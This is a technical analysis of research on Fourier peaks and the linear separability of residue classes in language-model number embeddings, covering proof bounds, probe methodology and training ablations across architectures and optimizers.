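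To bound the accuracy, Fu and colleagues assume that B is larger than (T − 1)A, which is 45 here. The groups of ten numbers then don't overlap, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. With one coordinate, each class's score is a straight line in x. The highest of ten straight lines can change at most nine times, so the classifier can divide the number line into at most ten intervals, each assigned a single digit. Within an interval, that digit is right once in every complete cycle of ten, and possibly once more in an incomplete cycle. The accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1/T + (T − 1)/N, or 10.9%, where chance is 10%.

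### The height of the peak

Harmonic power is a total over several frequencies, whereas a peak has to stand above its neighbours. The proof only controls the total, so we need to check separately whether its embeddings have a peak. Since ⌊n/T⌋ = (n − (n mod T))/T, we can rewrite the embedding as

e(n) = (B/T)n + (A − B/T)(n mod T).

The first term is a straight line, and the second is a sawtooth that repeats every T numbers. A sawtooth with period T has no power outside the harmonics of 1/T, apart from its constant part, so everywhere else only the line contributes. For any available frequency ν above zero, write z = exp(−2πiν). The sum of n·zⁿ from n = 0 to N − 1 is N/(z − 1), and at the harmonics the sum of (n mod T)·zⁿ has the same value. The magnitudes are therefore

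|F_ν| = A√N/|z − 1| at the harmonics of 1/T

|F_ν| = (B/T)√N/|z − 1| at all other frequencies above zero.

Because |z − 1| hardly changes from one frequency to the next, each harmonic has about AT/B times the magnitude of its neighbours, and about (AT/B)² times their power. The condition B > (T − 1)A keeps the magnitude ratio below T/(T − 1), or 1.11 for T = 10, so the embeddings in the published proof have hardly any visible peak. At B = TA the sawtooth disappears, and the embedding is 5n when A = 5. This straight line has the same harmonic power of 206,250 but no peak. If B is larger than TA, the harmonics are weaker than their neighbours.

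The conclusion survives, because a different way of counting works for every positive A and B. The members of one class are B apart, so an interval of length L contains at most L/B + 1 of them. All N embeddings lie within a stretch of length (T − 1)A + (N/T − 1)B. A linear classifier divides this stretch into at most T intervals, so the number of correct answers is at most

[(T − 1)A + (N/T − 1)B]/B + T = N/T + (T − 1)(1 + A/B).

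Dividing by N gives the bound

accuracy ≤ 1/T + (T − 1)(1 + A/B)/N.

The next table applies these formulas with A = 5.

| B | S_W | Height of the peak relative to its neighbours, in magnitude | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.75 | about 1,670 | 100% |
| 5 | about 20,830 | 10 | at most 11.8% |
| 31 | about 800,750 | 1.6 | at most 11.0% |
| 46 | about 1,763,000 | 1.09 | at most 10.9% |
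| 50 | about 2,083,000 | 1 (no peak) | at most 10.9% |

The row for B = 5 is the counterexample needed to prove the theorem. Its peak has ten times the magnitude and a hundred times the power of the neighbouring frequencies, yet no linear classifier can get more than 118 of the 1,000 numbers right, which is a Cohen's κ of at most 2%. The new bound also covers Fu and colleagues' example, which uses the same T, N and A but a B below the 45 that their proof requires.

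If we fix A/B, which sets the peak's height, increasing N brings the bound as close to 1/T as we like, however high the peak is. At N = 1,000, though, the height matters in this construction. A peak with a hundred times the magnitude of its neighbours raises the bound to 19.9%, and with a peak a thousand times their magnitude, the bound no longer excludes perfect accuracy.

Residue classes can overlap despite a tall Fourier peak because the peak is tall only relative to nearby frequencies, while separability along a single coordinate depends on the power at all frequencies. With A = B = 5, the nine harmonics together have about 1% of the power at nonzero frequencies. The slowest wave, which completes one cycle over the whole range, has about 60% when we include its mirror image. The embedding rises steadily with n, which produces this slow wave and puts 3 and 993 far apart although both end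 in 3.

A few slow waves at the left edge of the spectrum have most of the total power, but a typical plot would make the period-10 pattern look dominant. Fu and colleagues plot their spectra in units of the median power, which is low because most frequencies have very little power. The period-10 pattern has more than 500 times the median.

### The same spectrum with separable classes

The counterexample works only because both terms lie on the same axis. In a summary on their project page, Fu and colleagues describe A and B as vectors on "independent axes", which would make the classes perfectly separable. If A and B point in different directions, some direction is perpendicular to B but not to A. Along that direction, the term B⌊n/T⌋ is zero and the ten classes sit at ten evenly spaced points. A linear classifier can then identify the last digit of every number, however long B is.

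This failed version has the same power spectrum as the one that works. The formulas for the magnitudes still hold for vectors if we replace A and B with their lengths, so the magnitudes don't depend on the angle between the vectors. Suppose both vectors have length 5. If they are parallel, a linear classifier can be right at most 11.8% of the time. Rotating B until it is perpendicular to A raises the maximum accuracy to 100% without changing the power at any frequency.

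These two tables have the same power spectrum, so changing the threshold for what counts as a peak would not distinguish them.

### Fisher's ratio

Embeddings in real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a classifier is free to ignore the noisy ones. Fisher's ratio measures how well a direction v separates the classes by dividing the variance of their means by the variance inside them:

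vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v.

The largest value over all directions is λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B), the largest eigenvalue of the matrix S_W⁻¹S_B.

Projecting every embedding onto v turns the table into a sequence of N values. By the Fourier identity, the Fisher ratio along v equals this sequence's power at the harmonics of 1/T divided by its power at all other frequencies above zero. A direction therefore separates the classes well if nearly all the variation along it repeats every T numbers. The usual spectrum adds up the power over all coordinates, so we cannot tell from it whether such a direction exists.

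Fu and colleagues bound the largest ratio from both sides. Write λ_min(S_W) and λ_max(S_W) for the smallest and largest within-class variance along any direction, and cond(S_W) for the condition number λ_max(S_W)/λ_min(S_W). The condition number is 1 if the embeddings spread equally in all directions, and large if they spread much more in some directions than in others. The bounds are

Φ_T / [N(T − 1)·cond(S_W)·λ_min(S_W)] ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Φ_T / [N·λ_min(S_W)].

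The variance of the class means along any single direction is at most their total variance, Φ_T/N. The variance within the classes along that direction is at least λ_min(S_W). Dividing the first limit by the second gives the upper bound.

The lower bound uses the fact that the T deviations μ_r − μ sum to zero, so they span at most T − 1 dimensions. Their total variance, Φ_T/N, is therefore split among at most T − 1 perpendicular directions, and the variance along at least one of them is at least Φ_T/(N(T − 1)). The within-class variance along that direction is at most λ_max(S_W) = cond(S_W)·λ_min(S_W).

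The upper bound is (T − 1)·cond(S_W) times the lower bound. With ten classes and a condition number of 1,000, the ratio is 9,000, so harmonic power may barely constrain separability.

These formulas require S_W to be invertible, which fails if some direction has no within-class variance. Fu and colleagues' own models have 1,024-dimensional embeddings. For T = 10, each class has 100 members, whose deviations from the class mean sum to zero and so span at most 99 dimensions. All ten classes together therefore span at most 990. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 34, all members of a class have the same position. If the class means differ there, the ratio is infinite, even for embeddings with no real structure. Fu and colleagues note that one can first project the embeddings onto at most N − T dimensions, but the ratio then depends on the projection.

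A high ratio also does not guarantee that a classifier can identify all T classes, because the ratio describes only the best single direction. Suppose an embedding encodes only whether a number is odd or even, with very little noise. The ratio for T = 10 is then very large, but a classifier cannot tell 1 from 3 and is right at most 20% of the time. The round-number example has the same problem, since nine of its ten classes share a single point.

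A low ratio also doesn't prove that the classes overlap. In the example with 499 even numbers at −1 and one at 499, the ratio is zero, but a threshold still classifies 99.8% of the numbers correctly. Fisher's ratio is most reliable when every class has roughly the same bell-shaped spread, without extreme outliers.

### Alignment with the noise

A two-dimensional example shows why the condition number does not settle the matter either. Let T = 2, and let the within-class variance be 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so that

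S_W = diag(100, 1)

and the condition number is 100. Put the means of the even and odd numbers 2 units on either side of the centre, which gives them a variance of 4. We can place them along either axis.

| | Means along the noisy axis | Means along the quiet axis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic power Φ_2 | 4N | 4N |
| Condition number of S_W | 100 | 100 |
| Largest Fisher ratio | 4/100 = 0.04 | 4/1 = 4 |
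| Accuracy with bell-shaped spread | about 58% | about 98% |

The two tables can have the same power at every frequency, since moving the class means from one axis to the other changes only the direction of the period-2 component. They also have the same condition number. Yet their Fisher ratios differ by a factor of 100, with one equal to the lower bound and the other equal to the upper bound. Tightening the bounds therefore requires knowing how the class means line up with the noise, in addition to Φ_T and the eigenvalues of S_W.

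The ratio is low only when the line between the two means is closely aligned with the noisy axis. If the line is tilted 10 degrees away from that axis, the largest ratio rises from 0.04 to 0.16, and at 30 degrees it is about 1. With either tilt, the best classifier measures mostly along the quiet axis rather than along the line between the means, because the noise there is much smaller, even though the means are closer together.

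A higher condition number can even make the classes easier to separate. If the tilt stays at 10 degrees and the variance on the quiet axis falls from 1 to 0.01, the condition number rises from 100 to 10,000 and the largest Fisher ratio rises from 0.16 to about 12, because the small part of the signal on the quiet axis now has almost no noise. If the condition number rises because the noisy axis becomes noisier, the ratio falls, though only slightly at this angle.

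Fu and colleagues' LSTM has more harmonic power at period 10 than their transformer, but its residue classes are not separable. They attribute this failure to the high condition number of the LSTM's within-class scatter, S_W. A high condition number makes the failure possible, but, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the bounds, the class means must also lie almost entirely along noisy directions. A direct test of this explanation would compare the directions in which S_W and the between-class scatter, S_B, are largest, as well as their eigenvalues.

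## How separability is measured and what a probe score means

Fisher's ratio describes only the best single direction, so Fu and colleagues judge separability mainly with a linear probe. The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, in which the probability that n belongs to class c is

p_c(n) = exp(w_c · e(n) + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · e(n) + b_k).

With ten folds, each probe trains on 900 of the 1,000 numbers and predicts the other 100. Repeating this with three random seeds gives 30 runs, and the reported score is their average. For a pretrained model, all 30 runs use the same embeddings, so averaging reduces the effect of any particular split but does not show how a retrained model would score.

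### From accuracy to Cohen's κ

The score is Cohen's κ, which for classes of equal size is

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

An accuracy of 87% at T = 10 gives κ = (0.87 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 86%. At T = 2, where guessing is right half the time, the same accuracy gives a κ of 74%. A probe that is always wrong scores −1/(T − 1), which is −100% at T = 2 and −17% at T = 7.

When some numbers lack a token, the classes are slightly unequal, but the effect is small. GPT-2 has 819 number tokens. If all 100 multiples of 10 are among them, a probe that always predicts "0" is right 12.2% of the time, which gives a κ of 2.5%.

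More seriously, a clearly positive κ can come from a coarser property than the one being tested. Suppose a probe can only tell odd numbers from even ones. At T = 4 it can narrow each number down to two of the four classes and be right half the time, so κ = (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 = 33%. Fu and colleagues call their own transformer's 34.9% at T = 4 nontrivial, but parity alone would give almost the same score.

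### Why the test numbers must be new

A linear classifier can fit any labelling of the 1,000 embeddings because they are normally in general position. This means that no embedding lies in the flat subspace through the others. For each class c, requiring a score of 1 for members and 0 for all other numbers gives 1,000 linear equations in 1,025 unknowns (the weights and the constant). General position makes these equations independent, so they have a solution for any labels.

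In these experiments, "linearly separable" means that a linear rule learned from 900 numbers also works on the other 100. In the literal sense, classes are linearly separable if some linear rule classifies every number correctly. The LSTM's residue classes are almost certainly separable in this sense, as they would be in a table of random vectors. Part (ii) of the theorem uses the literal sense, since it limits every linear classifier, including one fitted to all the answers. Fu and colleagues cite the LSTM as a practical case of the theorem, but its low probe score shows only that the fitted rule fails on new numbers.

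Random folds also make the test fairly easy, because when 347 is in the test set, most of 337, 357 and 247 are in the training set. Holding out a whole block, such as 900 to 999, would test whether the rule extends beyond the range it was fitted on.

Because S_W is singular in 1,024 dimensions, computing Fisher's ratio requires either projecting the embeddings, as described earlier, or adding a small constant γ to the diagonal of S_W. Fu and colleagues presumably did one of these, since they report a condition number of 8,569 for the LSTM and a singular matrix has no finite condition number. They do not state which, or how many dimensions they kept. The choice can change the ratio greatly. For example, in a direction where the class means have variance 0.01 and there is no spread within classes, the ratio is 10 if γ = 0.001 and 0.1 if γ = 0.1. This makes it hard to interpret their finding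 that the LSTM's ratio is two orders of magnitude below the transformer's.

### Penalties and scale

Common software for logistic regression adds a penalty λ Σ_c ‖w_c‖² to the loss, which discourages large weights. The effect of the penalty depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every embedding is multiplied by s, dividing the weights by s keeps every score the same and divides the penalty by s². If one model's embeddings are a tenth the size of another's, the same λ gives a penalty a hundred times larger for the same scores.

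The penalty also favours directions with large variance. In the earlier example where parity was stored as ±0.01 beside noise of variance 1, confident predictions need weights in the hundreds, so a strong penalty would hide a noiseless signal. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance helps only if the noisy directions line up with the coordinates. Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because many rules then fit the 900 training numbers perfectly and the optimizer determines which one the probe learns.

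Fu and colleagues don't specify a penalty or any rescaling for the probe. This hardly matters for scores near 100%, but it matters for the LSTM, whose embeddings are spread very unevenly. Repeating the probe with a range of penalties would show whether the LSTM's score stays near zero.

### The one-dimensional baseline

The list of token counts also scores at chance, but the comparison is uneven because the list gives each number only one coordinate. Even the embedding e(n) = n, which encodes the number exactly, limits a linear classifier to the 10.9% calculated earlier for a straight line. A linear probe would fail on almost any single coordinate, whether or not it contained the last digit.

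The transformer trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers is a fairer control because its embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. It also scores at chance, which is much stronger evidence that frequency alone does not produce residue classes that a probe can read.

### Random labels

Researchers who probe language models for grammar worry that a probe might memorise its training words. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving every word a random but fixed part-of-speech tag. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

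They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP was thus barely more accurate on real tags but more than 20 points better at memorising random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's capacity.

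For number embeddings, testing a probe on numbers absent from training largely builds in the control-task check. Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on random labels is limited by the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. When the test numbers are all new, that share is zero and the expected accuracy is 1/T. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 1/T, and dividing it by 1 − 1/T gives κ. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task memorises the training words and guesses the most frequent tag for unseen ones. When the control task uses held-out numbers, the model can only guess.

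Random labels can still expose a confounder, a simpler property that correlates with the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of models that reason in steps, where success depends partly on how far along the chain a state lies. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, and trains the control probe with the same penalty as the real one. For numbers, the equivalent control would shuffle residue classes among numbers of similar frequency, and a probe that still did well would be relying on frequency.

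*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another baseline, in which the probe is trained on a randomised version of the model. Several studies found that a probe can decode a good deal even from random features. For e(n), this baseline is at chance because an untrained embedding table is a list of random vectors. The baseline is more informative for hidden states, the vectors inside the network's layers, because even an untrained network passes along which token it received.

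### Nonlinear probes

Fu and colleagues repeat their main experiments with an MLP probe that has one hidden layer of 64 units. The MLP can draw curved boundaries, so its failure rules out more than a linear probe's would, but its success is less informative because it may compute part of the answer itself. This may have happened in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), where an MLP probe on models trained on addition picked up a pattern that a linear probe did not. The pattern was gone by a later layer, so the paper attributes it to the probe partly solving the task.

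Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, devised a check for whether a probe is adding the numbers itself. They probed Google's Gemma 2 2B just before it answered three-digit additions, and could decode the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. The digits of both numbers were already decodable at layer 5, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, so a probe that could add would have decoded the sum early too. The sum became decodable only in much deeper layers, which suggests that the probe was not doing the addition.

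*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that more flexible probes also need more data, but a vocabulary with 1,000 number tokens provides only 1,000 examples. If an MLP fails to learn n mod 7 from 900 of them, it may have had too few examples, even if the representations contain the information.

Fu and colleagues' third probe is a recursive feature machine (RFM), a kernel method. It predicts a number's class from training numbers with nearby embeddings, measures which directions affect its predictions most, stretches the space along those directions, and repeats. Because it learns which directions to stretch, a few noisy directions should affect it less than they affect a probe that treats all directions equally. If it fails, there is probably no small set of directions along which neighbouring embeddings tend to share a class, or at least none that 900 examples reveal.

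### Circular and regression probes

A circular probe, which picks the class whose assigned angle is nearest, can fail even when a linear probe is perfect. Suppose an embedding stores parity in one coordinate and n mod 5 on a circle in two others:

e(n) = ((−1)ⁿ, cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5)).

This embedding has peaks at periods 2 and 5 but no variation at period 10. Its ten last-digit classes sit at the corners of a five-sided prism, where a linear classifier can separate them all. No projection puts all ten near their assigned angles, because that would require variation at period 10.

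A failed circular probe therefore rules out only a circular arrangement of the classes, which may still be separable. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* interprets such a failure the same way, because the models answer more accurately than the circular probe can decode their digits.

A successful circular probe doesn't prove that the model stores a circle. If the ten class means are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points in a plane, including points on a circle.

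The term "linear probe" is confusing because some papers use it for a regression that predicts the digit as a single number, w · x + b, rounded to the nearest integer. Sun and colleagues compared this regression with logistic, circular and MLP probes on the same hidden states. The regression failed in every layer, while the other three reached about 92% accuracy on the first digit of the model's answer. The regression fails because it cannot separate digits arranged in a circle. When ten digits are evenly spaced around one, the best regression predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and about 1.9 for both 1 and 3. A paper reporting that "linear probes fail" on numbers may therefore be describing embeddings that logistic regression would classify almost perfectly.

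### Recovering the whole number

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) try to recover n itself, a harder task (*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*). Each number has only one embedding, so an ordinary classifier has no examples from which to learn weights for a held-out number. Their sinusoidal probe avoids this problem by describing every integer with a fixed list of sines and cosines. It learns two linear maps into a 100-dimensional space, one from the embeddings and one from these lists, and picks the integer whose mapped list best matches the mapped embedding. The lists for held-out integers are known in advance, so the probe can identify numbers it wasn't trained on.

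With 20-fold cross-validation, accuracy was near-perfect for almost all Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. It was zero for random vectors and for embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, where the sinusoidal probe did poorly although the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. When this probe fails, it shows that the embeddings do not follow the assumed waves, but it gives little evidence about whether the model can distinguish the numbers. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) applies the probe to hidden layers and treats its accuracy as a lower bound, because the probe makes errors of its own.

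In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained a separate circular probe to predict each digit of a number from hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 for training and 200 for testing. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% and 92% of the test numbers, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Other bases typically stayed below 20%, although base 5 did better.

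The other bases are a useful control because the hidden states and the type of probe are the same. Small bases are at a disadvantage because more digits must be right at once. But 97.7% accuracy per digit, which gives 91% overall for four decimal digits, would still give 77% for eleven binary digits.

Levy and Geva also tried placing the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions, and got under 1% right. Neighbouring positions on that circle are 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on a circle for a single digit. The result rules out one very precise circle, but a coarser one that encodes approximate size could still exist.

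### Scores for eight pretrained models

Fu and colleagues ran the linear probe on the token embeddings of eight pretrained models. The table gives κ in percent for seven of the nine moduli they tested.

| Model | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 4 | T = 3 | T = 9 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
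| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 73.7 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 48.5 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

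All eight models have near-perfect probe scores at T = 2, 5 and 10, the three moduli for which the last digit alone determines the class. The scores at T = 7 act as a control because they come from the same embeddings and the same kind of probe. They are near or below zero in seven of the eight models, which shows that the probe's flexibility does not explain its success at T = 10.

Six of the models score consistently below chance at T = 7, although Fu and colleagues describe the low scores as chance. Similar spelling may explain this. Two numbers that differ in only one digit are in the same class modulo 7 only if that digit differs by exactly 7, which is true of 6.7% of such pairs. A probe that classified new numbers by their resemblance to such neighbours would have a κ of about −9%, and the six models average −10%.

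Six of the eight models score above 30% for T = 3, so the results vary much more than the summary "mostly at chance" suggests. Size does not fully explain the differences, because Mamba-2.8B scores about twice as high as Falcon-Mamba-7B. The high scores show that these embeddings contain more than a separate code for each digit. If an embedding were just the sum of three vectors, one per digit, the class means for T = 3 would nearly coincide, because a single digit carries almost no information about n mod 3. A logistic probe would then stay close to chance. Llama-3-8B scores 99.8%, so its embeddings must encode something that depends on all three digits together, such as a wave of period 3. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings do so even for T = 7, where its κ of 84.4% corresponds to an accuracy of 87%.

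Embeddings can contain a number's remainder modulo 7 even when the probe score at T = 7 is low. The sinusoidal probe recovers the exact number from Llama 3 embeddings, and the exact number determines the remainder. Llama-3-8B's embeddings therefore contain n mod 7, but not in a form that a linear probe can learn from 900 examples.

Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, using the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer. For the seven models in the table other than DeepSeek-V3, κ is at least 97.7% at T = 2, 5 and 10, and between 88.4% and 99.0% at T = 1,000. They consider this a harder test because the last token alone does not determine the number, so the model has to carry information across tokens.

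For most of these moduli, however, the last token is enough to determine the remainder. Llama 3 splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and 456 is the remainder modulo 1,000. If the numbers are drawn evenly, about 90% have six digits and split this way. The three Llama models score 88.4%, 92.1% and 92.1% at T = 1,000, roughly what a probe could achieve from the last token alone. Memorisation is also possible again, because a held-out number can share its last token with many training numbers. Keeping the last tokens of the test numbers out of training would prevent this, and probing an untrained network would show how much the token's identity contributes.

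At T = 7, the remainder depends on every token of the number. All seven models score between −1.8% and 2.7%.

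## Training experiments that separate peaks from separability

The eight pretrained models differ in size, training text and design, so comparing their probe scores cannot isolate what makes residue classes separable. Fu and colleagues therefore trained smaller models from scratch, changing one factor at a time.

The reference model is a transformer with 12 layers and 320 million parameters, 131 million of them in the embedding table. It uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, so each number from 0 to 999 has its own token. It is trained for one pass over about 9.4 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. At T = 10 its κ is 85.4%, so the probe identifies the last digit of about 87% of held-out numbers.

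### Removing information from the training text

Ordinary text contains clues to a number's last digit. English ordinals, for example, put "st" after 21, 31 and 101, but "th" after 24 and 37. Suppose an embedding recorded only a number's ordinal ending. Of the numbers from 0 to 999, 270 take "st", "nd" or "rd", which reveals their last digit. The other 730 take "th", and a classifier that assigns them all the same digit is right for at most 100. Its overall accuracy is then 37%, which gives a κ of 30%. Real text rarely contains ordinals like 437th, but the example shows how much one spelling habit could contribute to a classifier's accuracy.

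Fu and colleagues removed such clues in four ways. Unigram Replace, the control from earlier sections, replaces every number token with a random draw from the overall number frequencies. Swap Numbers keeps the words but replaces each passage's number tokens with a run of successive number tokens from other documents. The model can still learn which numbers tend to follow one another, but the numbers are no longer related to the words around them.

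The other two methods leave the text unchanged and restrict which earlier tokens the model can attend to. Isolate-k cuts each passage into segments containing at most k number tokens, with each cut halfway between two numbers. Attention cannot cross a cut, so with k = 1 the model never processes two number tokens together. Context length ℓ cuts the passage into windows of ℓ tokens, regardless of where the numbers are.

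| Training condition | What the model can still learn about a number | κ at T = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | everything in a context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4 |
| Isolate-8 | its text and up to 7 other number tokens | 77.2 |
| Context length 64 | everything within 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Isolate-2 | its text and 1 other number token | 53.0 |
| Context length 8 | everything within 8 tokens | 51.7 |
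| Context length 4 | everything within 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Isolate-1 | its text only | 45.0 |
| Context length 2 | the token next to it | 40.6 |
| Swap Numbers | its frequency and the numbers around it | 28.8 |
| Unigram Replace | its frequency only | about 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained in every condition, and the spectra were nearly identical. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of pretrained models, because the architecture, optimizer and embedding table size stayed the same. The Fourier identity shows that the spectrum determines the ratio of total between-class scatter to total within-class scatter. If the spectra match at every frequency, that ratio is the same in all ten conditions, so the fall from 85.4% to chance must come from how the scatter is distributed over directions.

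Unigram Replace fails because of a symmetry. If 347 and 562 are equally common, swapping them throughout the altered text produces an equally likely text. Any difference between their embeddings must therefore come from the random initial values or from chance in the draws, and neither depends on the last digit. Only frequency could separate the classes, but a probe given only a number's frequency scores at chance.

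Four of the conditions nearly form a two-by-two experiment. κ is 85.4% with links to both the surrounding words and other numbers, 45.0% with only the words (Isolate-1), 28.8% with only the other numbers (Swap Numbers), and about zero with neither. Each source can produce some separability by itself, but far less than the two together. We cannot turn these scores into percentage contributions, because κ need not add up across sources.

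The Isolate conditions are harder to interpret because they also shorten the context. If one token in 10 were a number, segments at k = 1 would average about 10 tokens, and their 45.0% would be only slightly below the 51.7% for windows of 8 tokens. Most of the loss relative to Original could then be due to the short context. If one token in 60 were a number, the closest comparison would be the 72.0% for windows of 64 tokens, and separating the numbers would explain much more of the loss. Counting the number tokens in FineWeb-Edu would show which case is closer. A more direct control would cut the text at random places into segments of the same lengths.

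Isolate-1 also splits long numbers. The tokenizer turns 2019 into 201 and 9, which must go into different segments, so the model cannot learn how years and other long numbers continue. Swap Numbers keeps the two parts in order but can put several words between them, so its score may understate how much models learn from numbers that occur together.

Short windows can also reduce the training signal. The first token of a window has nothing before it, so if the model makes predictions only within windows, a window length of 2 gives one prediction for every two tokens, about half as many as in the Original condition. Yet this model reaches 40.6% by learning only which token follows which. Llama 3's tokenizer usually makes the space before a number a separate token, and a space alone gives no information about which number comes next. Much of the information probably comes from the token after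 the number, such as a percent sign or an ordinal ending.

### Parity, remainders modulo 5 and last digits

The transformer trained on unaltered text has a κ of 96.1% at T = 2 but only 63.5% at T = 5. The second score is surprisingly low, since a number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5. If we converted each digit predicted by the T = 10 probe to its remainder modulo 5, we would be right at least 87% of the time, for a κ of about 84%, much higher than that of the probe trained directly on T = 5.

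The scores may differ because the two probes can use different waves. Each class modulo 5 combines two last digits, such as 3 and 8. Moving from 3 to 8 reverses the sign of waves with periods 10, 3⅓ and 2, so these cancel in the class mean, and only periods 5 and 2.5 remain. The T = 10 probe can use all five. Parity and the remainder modulo 5 together determine the last digit, but combining separate probes for the two would identify it at most 71% of the time. The gap between the scores therefore suggests that waves of period 10 and 3⅓ help considerably in identifying the last digit in this model.

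Parity also degrades less than the last digit when information is lost. Under Isolate-1, κ falls from 96.1% to 85.9% at T = 2, but from 85.4% to 45.0% at T = 10, so testing a single modulus only partly shows how much structure a perturbation removes.

### Architectures and optimizers

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the network. Besides the transformer, they trained an LSTM, which passes its state through nonlinear gates, and two linear recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, in which each new state is a linear function of the old one. Gated DeltaNet stores associations between vectors in a matrix and partly erases an old association before writing a new one under the same key. Mamba-2's state decays at a rate that depends on the input.

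They also compared two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW rescales the update to each weight separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it has a similar size in every direction.

| Network | κ at T = 10 with Muon (%) | κ at T = 10 with AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

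All of these networks have the peaks, and the three successful ones have nearly identical spectra under both optimizers. Mamba-2 learns separable residue classes without attention, so attention is not necessary for them. The transformer ranks first with Muon and Mamba-2 ranks first with AdamW, so the table does not show that transformers are best at learning these classes. Changing the transformer's optimizer from Muon to AdamW reduces separability about as much as cutting its context from 1,024 tokens to 64.

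Muon must affect the embedding table mainly by changing the rest of the network, which changes the gradients that reach the table. *convergent llama 300M muon isolate*, the model card for one of the published models, lists Muon for the weight matrices but AdamW for the embeddings. The learning rate for the embeddings is the same in both sets of runs.

Different learning rates could change the scores in this comparison. Fu and colleagues list one rate for each optimizer, and the rate for the weight matrices is ten times higher with Muon. With only single scores, it is also hard to tell whether AdamW's 3.4-point advantage for Mamba-2 exceeds the normal variation between random seeds. The 13-point difference for the transformer is less likely to be due to chance.

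Two older methods trained on the same text have κ values between those of the LSTM and the linear recurrent networks. At T = 10, κ is 29.3% for Word2vec and 27.1% for PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information). For each pair of words, PPMI takes the logarithm of how much more often they appear together than chance would predict, and replaces negative values with zero.

These scores help answer whether text distinguishes last digits in general or only picks out round numbers, which the theory of co-occurrence left open. An embedding that separated numbers into only three groups: multiples of 10, other multiples of 5, and all the rest, could have a κ of at most 22%. Both methods exceed that, so co-occurrence must distinguish at least some of the other last digits.

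But the scores are far below the transformer's. The proofs by Karkada and colleagues and by Storan and colleagues concern word embeddings of this kind, so they don't account for most of the separability in the larger networks. Even the transformer trained under Isolate-1, which never processes two number tokens together, scores 45.0%. Fu and colleagues conclude that predicting the next token extracts more modular structure than the older methods do. The methods also differ in number of layers, so the training objective may not be the only reason for the gap.

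### The LSTM and its missing residual connections

The LSTM is the clearest example of peaks without separability. It has more harmonic power at period 10 than the transformer, but linear probes on its representations stay near chance at every modulus.

On their project page, Fu and colleagues call this failure architectural rather than a matter of capacity, because an LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better. That experiment cannot support their conclusion, because if the 12-layer LSTM failed for being too small, a smaller one would fail too. Outside its embedding table, the 12-layer LSTM has 101 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 189 million, and the 4-layer LSTM has only about 34 million. The experiment does make it less likely that the 12-layer LSTM failed because it had too many layers to train well.

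Adding residual connections to the LSTM provides better evidence. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer. Transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 normally have such connections, but this LSTM did not. When Fu and colleagues added them to the 12-layer version, κ rose from about chance to 85% at T = 2 and 39% at T = 10. Simple residual connections add no weights, so lack of capacity cannot explain the original failure at T = 2. The result also means that recurrence through nonlinear gates does not prevent a network from learning separable classes.

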